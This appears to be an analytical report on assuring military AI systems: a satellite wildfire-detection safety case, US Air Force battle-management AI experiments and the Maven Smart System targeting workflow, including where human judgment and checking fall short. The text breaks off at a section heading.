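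For verification, a team from another organisation collected images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Greater Tokyo, southern New England and the Canadian prairies, without telling the developers which ones contained fires. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections. It passed on all but one of the others, where it put the fire in the wrong place, and nobody yet knows why. The doubtful labels for hot spots in cities are a likely cause of the urban failures, although Hawkins and colleagues don't test this. The outside team found a serious fault that the internal tests had missed. However, its images included no fires between 30 and 100 metres long, only larger ones and ones smaller than the network has to detect.

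Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the safety case should state that the network is unsuitable for cities. This corrects the claim but doesn't change the system, so the satellites will still photograph Portland and someone will have to discard the resulting alerts.

The network had not yet flown on the satellites when the paper came out, so the evidence on deployment comes from a simulation in which the developers connected realistic hardware and fed it Landsat images of Oregon. They had hoped to check the results against FIRMS, but the two satellites had photographed the fires at different times, so they judged the images by eye, using three standards of strictness for ambiguous cases. The network made 921 detections.

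| Standard | Fires missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Even by the critical standard, the network missed under 1% of fires, well within its limit. The false alerts are harder to interpret. Hawkins and colleagues report that the network met the limit of 52 by the first two standards and "marginally missed" it by the third, although the third count was 96, nearly twice the limit. They also say the detections came from a satellite pass, but the limit is for a month. With one such pass every day, the moderate count would come to 810 a month. Most days would have fewer fires than that pass did, but comparing its count with a monthly limit can't show that the network meets the requirement.

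### A framework for whole systems

The York case covers one component. In April 2025, Kapusta and colleagues, from the Defense Department's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, proposed a framework for making the argument about an entire system. The top-level claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will do what it is for, at an acceptable risk, throughout its life. This covers the mission as well as safety, so a fire-alert system that never sent an alert would fail the claim, even though it would never direct anyone to a false emergency.

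The work has three phases. In the first, *prepare for assurance*, developers describe the mission need and the system, then define the claims and plan how to support them. In the second, *establish assurance*, they test the system, fix the problems they find, retest it and submit the case to reviewers. In the third, *maintain assurance*, they monitor the system in use, control changes such as retraining, and reassess it at intervals or after an incident.

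Developers decompose the system in the fourth of the preparation phase's eight steps. They record each AI component's algorithm, model and data, and the reasons for the design. They also identify how AI, people and other systems interact, what effects might follow and who will be accountable. They define the claims in the next step, so they should have this description to work from. But Kapusta and colleagues give no rule for deriving claims from the description, so a developer could describe interactions without writing a claim about any of them.

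Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave much else to developers, including how to assess risks, how to evaluate the system, who does which job, and how much risk or error is acceptable. This lets a programme reuse its existing tests and standards, which matters to them because they want deployment to be faster as well as safer. The wildfire developers could have followed every step and still had to find the 200-metre and 95% figures themselves. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use will need more detail, and list templates, examples and a database of common hazards as future work.

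There is no public sign that the department has adopted the framework or formally replaced it. In August 2026 the AI office's web page on assurance carried only the words "Coming Soon". In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department had already refocused the office on supporting seven priority projects. The strategy also calls for removing "blockers" in testing and certification and for deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). That deadline would leave little time for repeated testing and review. In Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the department to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. That framework may be the replacement, but a framework for models could easily omit the people and other systems around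 them.

### Splitting the top claim

The table below shows one way to split the top-level claim for the wildfire system by workflow step, algorithm and human touchpoint. The sub-claims are illustrative, and the last column gives the support Hawkins and colleagues offer for each.

| Part | Sub-claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Step: satellites photograph Oregon | A satellite passes often enough to allow a warning within three hours | A description of the orbits |
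| Algorithm: supervised learning | The network finds 95% of the fires in its scope and places them correctly | Test results, outside cities |
| Step: alerts travel to the ground | Alerts arrive promptly and none go missing | A calculation of transmission time |
| Touchpoint: the fire service | Dispatchers act on true alerts and recognise false ones | None |
| Touchpoint: engineers compare alerts with other fire data | Somebody notices if the network gets worse | A plan to do so |

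The algorithm family determines what evidence the second row needs. Because the network learned from labelled examples, its developers have to defend the labels and the range of conditions in the images. A hand-written rule about brightness would have faced the same system requirements, but a reviewer could have read it.

### True parts, false whole

Every sub-claim in the table could be true and the top-level claim still false. The whole system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, and the network alone may be almost 180 metres out, which leaves about 20 metres for all other errors combined. The satellite passes over the ground at 7.14 kilometres a second, so a clock error of three milliseconds would use up that remainder. If engineers proved that the satellite's estimate of its own position is accurate to within 100 metres, that might satisfy a reviewer who looked only at the satellite,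 but an alert could still be 280 metres from the fire. The real margin may be wider, because the instrument can resolve 10 metres a pixel, and at that resolution a six-pixel error would be only 60 metres.

The three-hour limit has a larger gap at night, because the network's requirements exclude night images. They would not cover a fire that started at ten in the evening until seven the next morning, so the fire service could wait nine hours even if the satellites flew on schedule and the network met all its requirements.

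A third conflict is between checking an alert and acting on it early. Hawkins and colleagues note that responders may be able to check alerts against local observations, which makes false alerts less harmful. The satellites could also give warning hours earlier than existing services, but a dispatcher who waits for somebody on the ground to confirm a fire loses those hours.

Such gaps are a normal feature of assurance cases. As *CoDefeater* (2024) explains, sub-claims usually support the claim above them without guaranteeing it. An author can make the logic airtight by adding a premise:

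all the sub-claims are true + nothing outside them could make the top claim false → the top claim is true

The conclusion now follows, but the added premise is the hardest to support, because it covers every interaction and omission nobody has thought of.

Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that engineers start from a hazard to the whole system and work down, rather than building the top claim out of the parts. A requirement on a part is then already a share of a requirement on the whole. Done carefully, this would solve the location problem, because the engineers would divide the 200 metres between the network and everything else. They would treat the 95% in the same way, whereas Hawkins and colleagues passed that figure on to the network unchanged. If the radio link then lost 1% of alerts, a network that only just met its requirement would leave the system at 94%. To allow for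 the loss, the engineers would have to set the network's requirement at 96%.

However, working down from a list of hazards protects only against the hazards on that list. The York case rests on the explicit assumption that the earlier safety process identified the right requirements, and Hawkins and colleagues cover neither that process nor the case for the whole system in their paper. Hazard analysis with STPA is one way to make the list more complete.

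The method also reaches a limit at the network itself. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement down to the code that fulfils it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) points out that with machine learning they often can't trace it that far, so they can't be sure that the software meets the requirement. The directive, known as JSP 936, therefore requires information to flow up as well as down. Developers must look for hazards that the AI itself introduces, such as false alarms over cities, and report them to the engineers responsible for the whole system. This makes the reply much stronger, provided that those engineers are still revising the list when the reports arrive.

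### Arguing for the answer you want

People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called its safety case "riddled with errors" and "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" that had missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the review and notes that Nancy Leveson, who helped create STPA, similarly criticizes safety cases in general for confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

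Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support the method, and Hawkins led the wildfire study. They reject some criticisms of the method, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only when development is over, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that most other safety activities have not been shown to work either.

The wildfire case shows some signs of bias. The cut-off that excluded small false alarms, the division by all the tiles, the use of a nationwide limit for a single state and the description of a miss as "marginal" all favour the system. These choices don't prove bias, and readers can spot them only because Hawkins and colleagues published the numbers. The team also let outsiders choose the verification images and reported the result when every city failed.

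*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for reforming assurance cases, says that outside reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive late and only occasionally. It recommends making doubt part of the case from the start. Authors search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument, and record each one with their answer to it. They can also write a *countercase*, an argument that the top claim is false. Someone assigned to argue that the wildfire system would leave fire services uninformed would probably notice the missing night images quite soon.

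*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the idea to companies that write safety cases for their own AI models. Developers would make the strongest argument they can, and a systematic search for defeaters would counteract their bias. The search can also become a formality if a team lists objections and dismisses them without properly considering them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording the reason for each dismissal so that reviewers can check it. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

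Kapusta and colleagues' framework has less protection. It requires a review by suitable stakeholders, but it defines a system as "assured" once they are confident enough in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. It tells developers to repeat the second phase until they get that acceptance, and the phase has no step for giving up. Persistent developers could therefore succeed by improving the system or by wearing down the reviewers. JSP 936 is stricter, because it forbids a project from using AI if the difficulty of assuring the AI system creates too much risk.

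### What developers have to map

The Defense Department has another tool that does some of the same things. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, from the AI office's Responsible AI toolkit, has developers map the uses of the AI onto the mission workflow and identify the critical paths. They also document how multiple AI capabilities will interact, and decide how much direct human control the system needs and when its decisions require a person's approval. The department now offers an AI Assurance Toolkit, apparently the same product under a new name. The toolkit is a self-evaluation, so a team that omits a step from its map may also be the one evaluating that map.

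JSP 936 has stricter requirements about people. Developers must identify everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it, including the targets of military action. For every context of use, they must state where people are involved and who is responsible. They must also analyse how work is divided between people and AI in every mode of operation, and consider failures that could spread from one system to another. Developers "should" also understand how an AI behaves among other systems, but the directive uses "should" for good practice rather than a duty.

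The ministry describes the directive as a goal to work towards, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the directive's rules on monitoring are not yet in contracts. If the wildfire developers had to follow the directive, they would have to analyze who does what and decide whether the network, an engineer or a dispatcher discards the false alerts from Portland.

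## The US Air Force's experiments with AI in single battle-management decisions

The British directive asks developers to work out how people and AI share the work. The US Air Force has spent several years doing this for battle management, the job of directing forces during an operation. Air battle managers follow radar tracks, messages and radio calls, decide what to do about each aircraft, ship or other object that matters, and find units to do it. One strike may need two aircraft with different weapons, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that putting such a package together is slow.

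In its notice for the first of a series of experiments, the U.S. Air Force complained that new command systems share and display information but leave people to make all the decisions. Since April 2025, it has given software developers two weeks at a time to help with one or more of those decisions, and has compared the results with those of unaided crews.

### Thirteen decisions

The experiments follow the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, an engineering description of the decisions people make in command and control and the information each decision requires. It is not an AI model, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes it as one.

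The Air Force wanted such a description because analysts who watched existing headquarters could describe how those headquarters worked but not how well. Meanwhile, companies were designing tools around old or mistaken ideas of the job, and those tools could help commanders make bad decisions faster. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*, Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia compares the functions of battle management to black boxes and says "we don't even know how the black boxes interact with each other".

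The model has 52 functions, each a specific choice, in four areas: battle command, planning, analysis and management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). Battle management has 13 of them. A speaker in the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024) says planning has 12. The grouping may have changed, because a later call for proposals from the U.S. Air Force (2026) lists only command, planning and battle management.

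Some of the 13 functions are broad, such as "parse orders and plans", but the experiments concern three narrower ones, each of which provides input to the next. The enemy radar in this table is an invented example.

| Function | What somebody has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive actionable entity | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | The force could bomb the radar, jam it or keep watching it |
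| Match effectors | Which units or weapons could carry out each action, in ranked order | To jam it, a jamming aircraft would be best and a cyber unit second |
| Generate battle courses of action | What else each match needs, and when | The jamming aircraft needs a tanker, an escort and a start time |

Like a mission thread, the model does not specify whether a person or a machine makes each decision. Brown says in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* that its purpose is to identify which tasks suit machines and which need people. These three functions cover two of the four stages of automation, analysing information and selecting a decision, so the software recommends actions but does not carry them out.

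### The 2025 sprints

The Air Force calls each experiment a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts them in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Battle managers first work through a simulated operation with their usual tools, which provides a baseline and lets the developers see what the job involves. The developers then write software, test it with the crews and revise it. Finally, the crews use it in a similar but not identical scenario.

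DASH 1, in April 2025, covered "perceive actionable entity". Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the Air Force's initial results. On average, crews with the software decided in a seventh of the time unaided crews took. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the unaided crews and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". If that means the same error rate, the software also produced about three times as many invalid solutions. The speed figure is for crews using the software, but the other figures are for the software alone, so they don't show how many of the extra solutions anyone examined.

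DASH 2 began in July 2025 and covered the "match effectors" decision. Six companies and a military team took part. The weapons available included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber units, which most of the crews had little experience with. According to the Defense Department's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department again reported that the software was about as accurate as people.

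DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the event, published similar figures in a statement from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team in charge of the series. He described the software as sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude, another member of the team, gave different timings in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and an airman who took part gave a third account of the baseline. Together they imply quite different gains:

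| Software | People | Implied gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Not given | 16 times (Ohlund) |
| Under 10 seconds | About 10 minutes | More than 60 times |
| 8 seconds | 16 minutes | 120 times |
| 10 plans in 8 seconds | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 400 times per plan |

If the software took less than ten seconds and was sixteen times faster than people, then people took less than three minutes, which fits neither of the other accounts. The speakers were probably describing different tasks or different ways of timing them. The software was clearly much faster than people, but exactly how many times faster is uncertain.

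Claude was also more cautious about quality, and said that not all of the software's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he describes subtle mistakes, such as choosing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. His caution is compatible with the official claim of human-level accuracy if the human crews also made many mistakes.

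In the DASH 3 experiment in September 2025, six companies and a military team built tools for generating courses of action, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and that the Air Force judged only 48% of those plans viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's answers as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not to use as they were.

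### Joining the steps in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, called MASH, that linked all three functions in a short workflow, after earlier experiments had tested them separately. Six companies and the military programmers built the tools, and Space Force personnel joined the crews. In each simulation, one developer's tool passed its output to another developer's tool through connecting software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

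Few results of the experiment are public. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund says that analysis is still under way and that "initial trends" resemble the earlier successes. The most specific figure comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who says that a task that had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier was now quick enough for them to do five or six. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley says that the operators also looked for flaws in the software's reasoning and reported them to the developers sitting behind them. The Air Force hasn't published which flaws the operators found, or how often an error in the first tool's output led to one in the second's.

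Another DASH followed in July, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The scenarios changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working. As soon as each run ended, the laboratory's software showed developers and operators how it compared with the baseline, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. That account contains no figures for speed or accuracy.

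### What testing one decision makes possible

By giving people and software the same narrow task, the Air Force can compare them directly. A wargame of an entire air campaign would show which side won, but little about whether a tool for matching weapons to targets had helped. With a narrow task, the Air Force can also decide in advance what to measure. The solicitation for DASH 2, posted on BidNet Direct, lists the number of decisions the human-machine team misses, how fast it decides, the number of errors it makes and the operator's confidence in the answer.

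Narrow tests also make faults easier to trace. In DASH 2, about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force concluded that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The wording suggests that the higher figure is an estimate rather than the result of a second run. Testing one step still let engineers find both the fault and a likely remedy there. Had they tested a complete strike, they might have seen only that the bomb missed, which could have had many causes.

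The infrared weapons are a harder case. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the host squadron, says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) that some tools gave wrong answers because the Air Force had supplied no weather data. People take account of clouds without being told to. A tester who looked only at the bad matches might have blamed the algorithm instead of the missing data. The Transformational Model is supposed to specify the information each function receives, but whoever writes the specification has to remember things that experienced people consider without noticing.

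The simulator still couldn't fully represent weather in DASH 3, so staff announced closed airfields and delays manually. The 97% figure therefore doesn't establish that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons under cloud.

### Who reads 6,000 options?

If a battle manager took 30 seconds to check each option, she would need 50 hours to check the 6,000 that the software produced in one hour. To have a human check every option, the Air Force would need 50 people working in parallel to keep up with one tool.

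The organisers' answer to this is that the tools rank their options. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If the battle manager reads only the top five for each problem, she has 100 to check, which takes 50 minutes of the hour. That is just about possible, but the ranking then determines which 295 options for each problem nobody reads. Her position is much like that of the hurricane reviewer who saw only the buildings the classifier had flagged.

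Reading five options protects her well against scattered mistakes. If each option independently has a 30% chance of being invalid, all five will be invalid in only about one problem in 400 (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). But errors caused by a missing fact are not independent. A tool that ignores clouds and favours infrared weapons could recommend those weapons in all five options and repeat the error on later problems.

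Claude's figures show how quickly checking can use up the time saved. The software wrote ten plans in 8 seconds, while the crew took 16 minutes, or 960 seconds, to write three. If checking a plan takes c seconds, then

time to produce ten checked plans = 8 + 10c

This reaches 960 seconds when c is about 95. A battle manager who needed two minutes for each plan would take longer to check all ten than the crew took to write its three, and the 400-fold gain would disappear. The software might still be worth having, because she would have more plans to choose from and could stop at the first good one.

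A similar calculation applies to the whole job. If one step takes up a share p of the total time, and software makes that step k times faster, then

gain in speed for the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k)

If a step that takes up half of a job's time becomes 400 times faster, the whole job becomes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The gain is smaller if the faster step also creates more checking for the next person. Sochia's account of MASH, in which each task took about ten minutes instead of nearly an hour, is a more useful guide to what a crew might gain than how quickly a tool answers. However, it is one officer's impression, and he had had another week of practice by then.

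DASH could measure this directly, and has partly done so. The headline result of DASH 1 was the time people and software together took to reach a decision, but for DASH 2 it was the time the software took to make a recommendation, which leaves out the time spent checking it. The Defense Department says its researchers collected data on operators' workload in DASH 2 but gives no figures.

Some of the extra work also moves from the battle manager to commanders. Ohlund points out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack, and can only prepare options for the commander who has that authority. If 20 crews each send that commander five well-prepared options, the commander has a backlog of 100 to review. Options that are sound individually may also conflict, for example when the best answers to two problems need the same tanker. The DASH 2 solicitation calls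 for tools that reveal such conflicts, but if the assessors judged each option separately, the percentage of valid options wouldn't show whether the tools do this.

Finney told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision, but how much protection this gives depends on what that person knows. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons, and that this was one reason to want software that suggested them. Such suggestions are useful because he might not think of them himself, but his lack of training also makes it harder for him to notice when one is wrong. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for giving AI narrow tasks, so that operators can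 still sense what a reasonable answer looks like. The DASH tasks are narrow in that each covers one decision, but the range of weapons is so wide that some operators lose that sense.

### How far to trust the comparison

The gap between 97% and 48% is the most striking result of the series, but Ohlund gave many of the reasons to treat it with caution. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, he explains that the organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual weapons data.

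People and software started with the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets. The people had to remember it under pressure, and often didn't. The company with the best tool had converted the spreadsheets to a common format and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Some of the tool's advantage may have come from this preparation. The Air Force could measure how much by giving another crew the prepared data in a searchable table, without AI.

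The 97% is also the best of several tools' scores, compared with a typical score for people, and picking the winner exaggerates its quality. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each producing valid plans 80% of the time, and assessors score 20 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores will average about 91% through luck alone. Such luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in DASH 3, but a fairer comparison would include the other tools' scores or retest the winner on new problems.

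Practice may also have helped, because the crews worked without the software first and had more experience of the exercise by the time they used it. This order was hard to avoid, since the developers needed to watch a baseline before they could build anything, but a final run without the software would show how much the crews had improved on their own.

Outsiders can't settle these questions from what the Air Force has published. It has not said how many operators took part, how many plans it scored in DASH 3 or what made a plan "viable". It has kept the companies anonymous and disclosed little about their algorithms, so a reader can't tell whether a particular kind of mistake came from a language model, an optimisation program or hand-written rules. Most of the figures come from press releases and interviews with the people in charge.

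Those people also have a stake in the result. The team that created the Transformational Model leads the experiments, and the squadron that hosts them writes the scenarios and enters its own programmers. Henley concludes that MASH "validated" the model. The published results suggest that software can perform three of the model's functions quickly, but the Air Force has not reported comparing this way of dividing the work with any other. A tool that chose the target, the weapon and the supporting aircraft together might do better, or it might be impossible to check. Zall, the colonel who developed the model, claimed less in 2025, saying the experiments had shown that the approach was technically feasible.

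### The case for short sprints

The organisers present a sprint as an experiment, not as proof that software is ready for war. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the host squadron's director of operations, calls it "true experimentation", unlike a test, which people expect to pass. After DASH 3, Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Claude said two weeks was too short to build in all the checks, and that developers of a real system would have more time.

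This approach has several advantages. Because the data are unclassified, companies can take part without waiting the months that approval for secret networks can take. Developers sit beside the people who will use their software and find out at once when they have misunderstood the job. The Air Force learns what to ask for before it signs a contract. It also discovers omissions, such as its failure to provide weather data, within a fortnight rather than after deployment, when they would be much more expensive to fix. Finney says the aim is to find out whether the process has improved, not to compare companies. Small samples and rough measurements are adequate for that purpose.

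The experiments are less adequate for the purpose officials described in July 2026. Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, who leads integration for Ohlund's team, said that once a capability "is validated here", the Air Force can move it to the classified networks that crews would use in a major war. The weaknesses of a quick experiment matter much more if its results help decide what gets deployed. Before using results that way, the Air Force would need to repeat the comparison with real weapons data and experienced crews, and measure the time until a person with the authority to act chooses an option.

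## Maven Smart System: human decisions in a targeting workflow

Maven Smart System is used in a real war for work related to that of the tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments, which matched simulated weapons to simulated targets. It gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on one map and marks objects that might be targets. It then passes each proposed strike from the analyst who examines the object to the commander who approves the attack, and then to the unit that fires. Specialists call such software a *decision-support system* because people make the decisions using its recommendations.

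### Who runs it, and where

The Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir stepped in, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*. The name now covers both a collection of algorithms, from several companies, that detect objects in images and Maven Smart System, the software in which soldiers use those algorithms. Palantir is the main supplier of Maven Smart System.

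Responsibility is divided too. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, ran the Maven programme, while the Defense Department's AI office paid for some of the Smart System's development. In December 2025 the department still described the Smart System as the agency's.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In March 2026 the department made it a program of record, a status intended to secure long-term funding. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

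The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

Maven's contribution to each strike is less clear. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of the strikes. But "supported" could mean anything from finding the target to storing the damage report.

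Accounts also conflict over the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scans and summarises documents. A tester would need to know which account is right, because a summary can omit a vital fact, while a list of suggested targets also determines which places anybody considers attacking.

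### From a detection to a damage report

Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole *targeting cycle*. They found possible targets, identified and located them, filtered out any that were unlawful or invalid, ranked the rest, assigned them to units and fired. Analysts then examined the damage.

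Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the corps, describes the middle of this process in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written in about mid-2023. After a satellite passes over an area, computer-vision models search its optical or radar images for objects such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The detections appear in real time on the map the whole staff uses. Analysts accept or reject them, and their decisions help improve the models.

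The staff then compare the detections with three documents that the commander has already approved. One lists the most valuable kinds of target, another sets the standard that information must meet before an attack, and the third matches kinds of target with ways of attacking them. Detections that qualify go to Target Workbench, a part of Maven, for ranking, and from there to the artillery's fire-control computers or to other forces. In an exercise in January 2023, the corps sent targets this way from North Carolina to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds.

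Albergotti reports that by 2026 Maven could also suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend munitions and fuel. The table below combines these accounts.

| Step | Algorithm reported | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Supervised learning, applied to images | Where to look and which algorithms to run |
| Identify | Supervised learning | Whether to accept the detection |
| Locate | Software combines sensor data by an undisclosed method | Whether the position is good enough for an attack |
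| Filter | Language models summarise documents | Whether the target is lawful and meets the commander's standards |
| Prioritise | Software suggests a ranking by an undisclosed method | Which targets matter most |
| Assign | Software suggests weapons by an undisclosed method | Which unit and weapon to use, and whether to approve the strike |
| Fire | None reported in Maven | When to fire, or whether to call it off |
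| Assess | None reported, though Maven stores the results | What the strike hit and whether to strike again |

A tester can't choose the right tests without knowing the methods. For example, if Maven learned its ranking from past choices, a reviewer would need to know who made those choices and whether they were good.

The commander approves the three documents before any detection arrives, so they are easy to overlook as a human touchpoint. One sentence in them could affect thousands of targets. If the standards allowed an attack on a building that nobody had looked at for a year, every later reviewer could follow them faithfully and still approve strikes on buildings that had changed hands.

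Soldiers also choose which algorithms to use. Probasco describes a unit that noticed a model's performance falling as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy decline. The phrase "a human approves every strike" leaves out this valuable form of control. This control works better for false detections than for missed launchers, because analysts see only the false detections.

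### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military ran a cell for urgent targets that many regard as the most efficient in its history. According to Probasco, that cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the XVIII Airborne Corps has shown that it can match the cell's performance with about 20 people using Maven. Army leaders hope that the system will help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike one. An officer from the corps told C4ISRNet in 2024 that his staff could pass a target in under a minute.

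The time available for each decision is

seconds per decision = (staff × 3,600) ÷ (decisions per hour × people who examine each one)

With 20 staff and 1,000 decisions an hour, one person has 72 seconds for each decision if all 20 do nothing else. On the same basis, a staff of 2,000 would have had two hours for each decision. If two people have to examine every target, each of the 20 staff has 36 seconds per target.

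That comparison is unfair to Maven, because many of the 2,000 people were presumably doing work that software now does in moments. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error, with staff collecting data, matching munitions and seeking permission by hand. Removing that work could give the remaining people more time to think. But someone who copies a target's details from one form to another may notice that something is wrong with them. When software transfers the details instead, such problems can be caught only by checks that someone has designed into the process.

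What designers build depends partly on how their customers judge them. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and championed the project, assessed the developers on targeting efficiency rather than the usual programme milestones. Probasco counts this as a strength because it left the team free to change direction. But this measure also gave them less reason to add a feature that would delay a strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm "so they don't get them".

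In a June 2023 exercise, the corps fed its analysts thousands of detections to see how they coped under pressure, and researchers used the results to improve the models. Chabrier-Montijo doesn't give the analysts' error rate, which would show whether 72 seconds is enough.

### Control before the moment of firing

The word "touchpoints" entered the defence debate in August 2018, when the United Kingdom submitted a paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints* to government experts discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva. Much of the discussion had been about whether a person must approve each attack. The United Kingdom argued that people also control a weapon through how they develop and test it, train its operators, plan the operation and set limits on its use, so governments should consider human control over the weapon's whole life.

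Treating human control as spread across development, planning and use suits Maven well, because the person who approves a strike depends on the engineers who chose the training images, the analysts who maintain the target records and the commander who set the standards. But this view can make control look stronger than it is. A government could point to a dozen human decisions made during development and planning even if the officer approving the strike has no time to notice that the situation has changed. Those decisions can't replace the officer's judgment when the necessary information only becomes available late in the process.

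The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. It also calls for rigorous testing and operator training. Senior officials must approve some weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, first before development and again before fielding.

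The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The weapon's software may find possible targets, alert the operator to them and rank them. Such a weapon must meet the general requirements but doesn't need the senior review.

The directive applies to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover software that only recommends targets unless that software is part of a weapon system. Maven appears to fall outside the directive when it sends approved targets to a separate fire-control computer. Probasco lists the directive first among the department's policies on responsible AI, together with a 2021 memorandum, but that doesn't extend it to planning tools that aren't part of a weapon system. The laws of war and the military's ordinary targeting rules still bind the people who use Maven. Even so, the department could automate almost every step before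 the commander's approval without triggering the senior review, as long as a person makes the final selection.

### Two views of the same decision

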